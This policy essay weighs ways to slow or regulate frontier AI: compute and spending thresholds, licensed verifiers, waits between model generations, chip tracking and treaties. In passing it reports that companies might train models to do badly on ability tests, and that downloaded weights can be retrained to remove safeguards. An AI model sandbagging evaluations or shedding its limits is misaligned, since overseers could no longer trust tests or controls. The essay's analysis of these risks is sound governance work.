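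The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the line but never lower it, yet it also requires them to set the line where it best captures the models that present a catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. The line can rise with the frontier if a model is dangerous because it is far ahead of everyone's defences, but if the danger is that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the line has to fall as that ability gets cheaper to develop.

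One practical argument for raising the compute threshold is that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold catches more and more ordinary models (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). But the same threshold becomes too loose for other models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question.

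Spending is a sturdier test because it doesn't weaken as training gets cheaper, and auditors already know how to check it. Under the bill, a "very large" developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. But the bill applies this test only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and many of their duties cover only those models. If the spending test stood alone, the law could cover all of a large company's models, which is close to the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025.

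### A licence for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors but would not require anyone to get permission to release a model. A large developer would have to register or pay $10,000 a day, though registering would only mean giving details such as its owners and contacts.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Every very large developer would then have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would examine both the models the company sells and those it uses only internally, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least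 every six months. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be badly controlled, unless it had warned the company and recommended an adequate fix.

Congress would be copying the approach that worked for commodity options in 1982, when the government supervised the exchanges and the exchanges supervised the traders. This arrangement is stronger than the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which doesn't require auditors to be licensed or their reports to be sent to the government.

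The bill gets around the lack of an agreed standard by asking each verifier to propose its own. Under their shared goal, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which covers events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. This goal is broad enough that two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. Officials might learn which tests work by comparing the verifiers' methods. But developers choose their verifier and may favour a lenient one, and the threat of losing a licence takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

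Developers would have to hire a verifier starting a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If no applicant qualified, developers could continue without one indefinitely. New Zealand's drug law had the opposite default, so every product stayed illegal when nobody could meet its standard.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary ban the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. The government could not use any other law to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so it could not cite them in another export letter like the one of June 2026. The courts could not normally review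 the first order until a final one replaced it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to have to go before a judge within 72 hours.

State attorneys general could request developers' reports and sue over violations, which would help the federal agency. Congress gave the options regulator similar help in 1978. In exchange, states could not impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers, and this limit would probably override much of California's law.

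### Amodei's principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter system at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. A developer would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it and again before using it internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would have to test it. The government could block its training, internal use or release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

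Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

This comes much closer to licensing models than the FRONTIER Act does, and it needs an authority that can tell when to refuse a licence. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but doubts that a good procedure can prevent contested decisions, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He would still rather have a government judge a company than have the company judge itself.

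Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would help the agency see what is going on there. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days and seven agreed questions, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow a problem for months. Placing five evaluators in each of ten companies would cost $17.5 million a year, at the $350,000 a year that a federal technical expert costs. That is slightly more than CAISI's whole budget, but a tiny fraction of what any of these companies spends.

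The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would require even more judgement. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit, perhaps 1 per cent a month. The project admits that this is an enormous risk, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also warns that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked, while a rule about computing shares would apply to every company equally.

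### A wait between generations

Under the speed limit in Amodei's plan, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The aim is to stop a chain in which each model builds a better successor before anyone has understood the last one. METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found that AI assistance was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast.

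An inspector would have to establish when the wait began and what staff did with the model during it. Deciding what counts as improving a future model is much harder than checking the date, because the same model might write training code and fix a security hole on the same day. The inspector would have to read logs of the company's internal use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such activity. It would ideally allow exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

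The words "significantly greater" raise another difficulty, because the wait would apply only if a test showed a large enough improvement. The AI Futures Project has proposed a simpler rule that needs no capability test. When doing AI research, companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. During that delay, it moved staff into security work and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

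Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that every small improvement is subject to it.

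| Rule | What an inspector must establish | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all training | Every working chip serves outside customers | Some progress continues anyway |
| No training above a compute line | How many operations each run used | The line loses meaning as efficiency improves |
| Licence or approval after tests | What the model can do and whether the controls work | There is no agreed pass mark |
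| Wait between generations | When training ended and what staff use the model for | Deciding what counts as AI research |

Enforcing a stop or a compute line mostly requires access to records, while the other rules also require expert judgement. A weak agency could therefore find it easier to start with either of these than with a licence, for the same reason that the options regulator could enforce its ban more easily than its licensing rules.

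### Can anyone define what to ban?

Campaigners who want to ban a kind of AI altogether usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits win, a judge will have to decide which training runs the five companies must cancel.

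The main objection, set out by a lawyer on the forum LessWrong in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), is that some proposals define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction, and nobody can prove that a system meets this definition until it is too late. A vague definition also encourages companies to do anything it does not clearly forbid, as they do with tax law. The lawyer expects an AGI ban to be modelled on the EU's AI Act, which prohibits selling and using certain systems but not developing them, and usually punishes violations with a fine.

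One reply is that courts apply vague definitions all the time, for example when they separate murder from manslaughter. The lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about a killing, and that the threat of prison keeps people further from breaking the law than a fine does. But Ireland's loosely worded drug law worked against head shops, whose owners didn't want to test it in court. Frontier developers also have a lot to lose, though they have far better lawyers than the head shops did and far more to gain by continuing.

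The lawyer's solution is to ban the steps that lead to the danger. Nuclear agreements and inspection rules use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than referring to weapons that might end civilisation. An AI ban might name a model's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have to test for an ability, and the AI Futures Project warns that a company might train its models to do badly on such tests. It thinks auditors could often catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it.

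Other proposals avoid defining AGI. The pause described above forbids an activity, whatever kind of model it would produce. A 2025 treaty draft that Lifland calls Plan S prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. Congress took the same approach to fentanyl's chemical relatives. The objection about definitions is therefore weak against a ban on large training runs, though it is strong against a ban on outcomes. The treaty's drafters accept that such a low threshold would forbid many harmless and useful models.

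### Finding the computers

A treaty or a long-lasting ban depends more on detective work than a domestic rule for five to ten American companies, because everyone knows who those companies are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three jobs: preventing rule-breaking on monitored computers, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden existing chips. It calls the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", measured as a compute threshold or the size of the smallest facility the method can catch.

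They expect the first two jobs to remain possible even if the compute threshold falls a long way. Inspectors could watch each monitored site with cameras and power meters, rerun some of the declared work to check it, and cut the power as a last resort. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need.

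Enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. A site with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100-chip site fits in a shipping container.

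Electricity records have similar limits, because investigators would have to visit many law-abiding sites to find one that broke the rules. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are thought to use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Bitcoin mines have the same steady demand, and the American government has counted 137 of them.

Sales records help more. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. They can't entirely rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips, though hiding one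 would be difficult.

Their figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do much better. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other, and what would happen after someone was caught cheating. China's hidden bitcoin mines are a discouraging precedent, since many survived a ban by a government that controlled the power grid, though some of those sites were probably far larger than a shipping container.

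In the table of clusters above, 10,000 chips need 290 days to do 10^26 operations, and a satellite would probably notice them. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold each year, 1,000 chips could match that result in 80 days two years later, and a satellite would probably miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, four of which set a firm limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the same rate of improvement, that thousandfold range represents less than four years of progress, so a treaty's limit would soon need revision wherever negotiators set it.

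### Which checks exist today

Many proposals rely on chips that would report the computations they run or block them. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware checks by how close engineers are to building them.

Several enforcement tools are ready now. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips, and for how long, for billing. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Governments can send inspectors into data centres, require developers to report large training runs, and control exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

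Other checks need ordinary engineering. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message quickly enough, since no signal travels faster than light. The servers for this might cost less than $1 million over several years. Identity checks on cloud customers and a worldwide register of chips are also feasible.

The checks a treaty would need most are still designs. No chip yet counts its operations with a secure meter that its owner can't alter. Researchers have sketched ways for a developer to prove what it trained without revealing trade secrets, but nobody has made these methods practical for frontier models. Off-switches that trigger unless an authority regularly renews its permission also need more research. A system that would keep chips from starting a training run until several governments approved it is speculative, according to Ansari. Many states would reject any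 switch that a foreign government controlled.

Ansari cites an estimate that secure chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only about 5 × 10^21 by the earliest of those dates, which is below the 10^22 threshold at which the draft treaty would start monitoring training. A trend extrapolated that far is unreliable, but it suggests that chip-based checks might arrive too late for the thresholds negotiators now have in mind. A short ban or licence would have to rely mainly on inspectors, company records and whistleblowers.

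### If the United States stopped

Amodei calls a pause both "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He would slow down, however, and according to Mowshowitz, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills, on chips and related matters, to limit China's progress.

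Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused and raced ahead, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay in front. They think learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China would last, so they would rather use the lead to bargain than rely on it to provide enough time.

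The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make frontier AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a modest American slowdown could provide that time, and a treaty would be a useful extra. If it takes ten years, no unilateral delay would be long enough, and an agreement with China would be necessary despite the difficulty of verifying compliance. Nobody can yet measure how much work remains.

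They also differ over what an American pause would do to China. The AI Futures Project argues that it would slow China down, because Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and may steal American methods. If so, America would lose less of its lead than the length of the pause suggests. But the more Chinese companies can do by themselves, the weaker this argument is, and a long pause would give them time to learn how.

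A deal could also become harder to keep the longer it lasted. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises an AI Futures Project plan under which countries would keep building data centres, and researchers would publish new methods while an international body decided which were too dangerous to use. Chips and forbidden methods would accumulate, and anyone who broke the deal could combine them and perhaps reach superintelligence within a week. A pause that also limited the number of chips would reduce this danger, but it would leave fewer chips for other uses.

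There have been small steps towards cooperation. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

### Models that anyone can download

Models with published weights weaken all of these designs, because their developers can't recall them. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them. It could stop the developer from offering more downloads, but it couldn't stop an unrelated person from using a copy they already have.

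Safeguards also fail more easily when users run a model themselves. Ansari found that working commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways of controlling a model in use, but most depend on a cooperative company running the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in limits. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

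An authority could therefore control published models only before release. A compute threshold or a licence could do that for an American developer, and the FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a reason for a new risk assessment. Neither a threshold nor a licence would apply to a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou unless China agreed to enforce it. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, which gives some idea of how much time there is. If developers of downloadable models kept their pace, the two-month delay that Lifland attributes to a 60- to 90-day wait would use up about a third of that gap, and a nine-month stop would use up all of it.

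These models are a reason to doubt that any American rule could keep a dangerous ability from spreading worldwide for long, but a weaker reason to let frontier development speed up. A new ability may reach everyone about half a year after the leading company develops it, and if so, slowing that company might also delay the copies.

### Which side the older cases support

The older cases support part of Amodei's warning about rivals. After China banned bitcoin mining, Nigeria banned crypto banking and Germany banned online casinos, foreign suppliers met much of the demand.

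Norway's slot machines show that a ban can hold when the product is hard to replace, as frontier AI currently is to some extent, because only a few companies can make the chips. When the Chinese Bitcoin miners left, the remaining miners automatically earned more, but an American pause would not give Chinese laboratories more chips. It might bring them more customers, and so more money to spend on chips if export controls let them buy any.

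The history gives less support to the idea that competition soon forces a government to lift a ban. Singapore's casino ban is a clear example of this, and Britain's ban on crypto notes is a partial one. But the American options ban and Germany's casino ban ended mainly for other reasons, and China has kept its crypto ban while Hong Kong licenses exchanges next door. None of these governments thought a rival might gain a decisive military advantage from the banned activity.

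The history of options regulation also gives some support for stopping early, since the regulator's officials later judged that a ban would have done little harm while the trade was small. Frontier AI is already a large industry, but there are still few companies to police. The AI Futures Project wants the government to learn to measure AI abilities while the rules hold companies back, much as the options regulator used its ban to prepare. However, its proposal has no equivalent of the test that Congress set for lifting that ban.

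The old cases offer little guidance on a deal with a rival. The closest is the 1986 enforcement agreement between American and British regulators, but neither government gained from the frauds it was promising to help stop. In a deal on AI, each side would give up something it wanted and would have to believe the other was doing the same.
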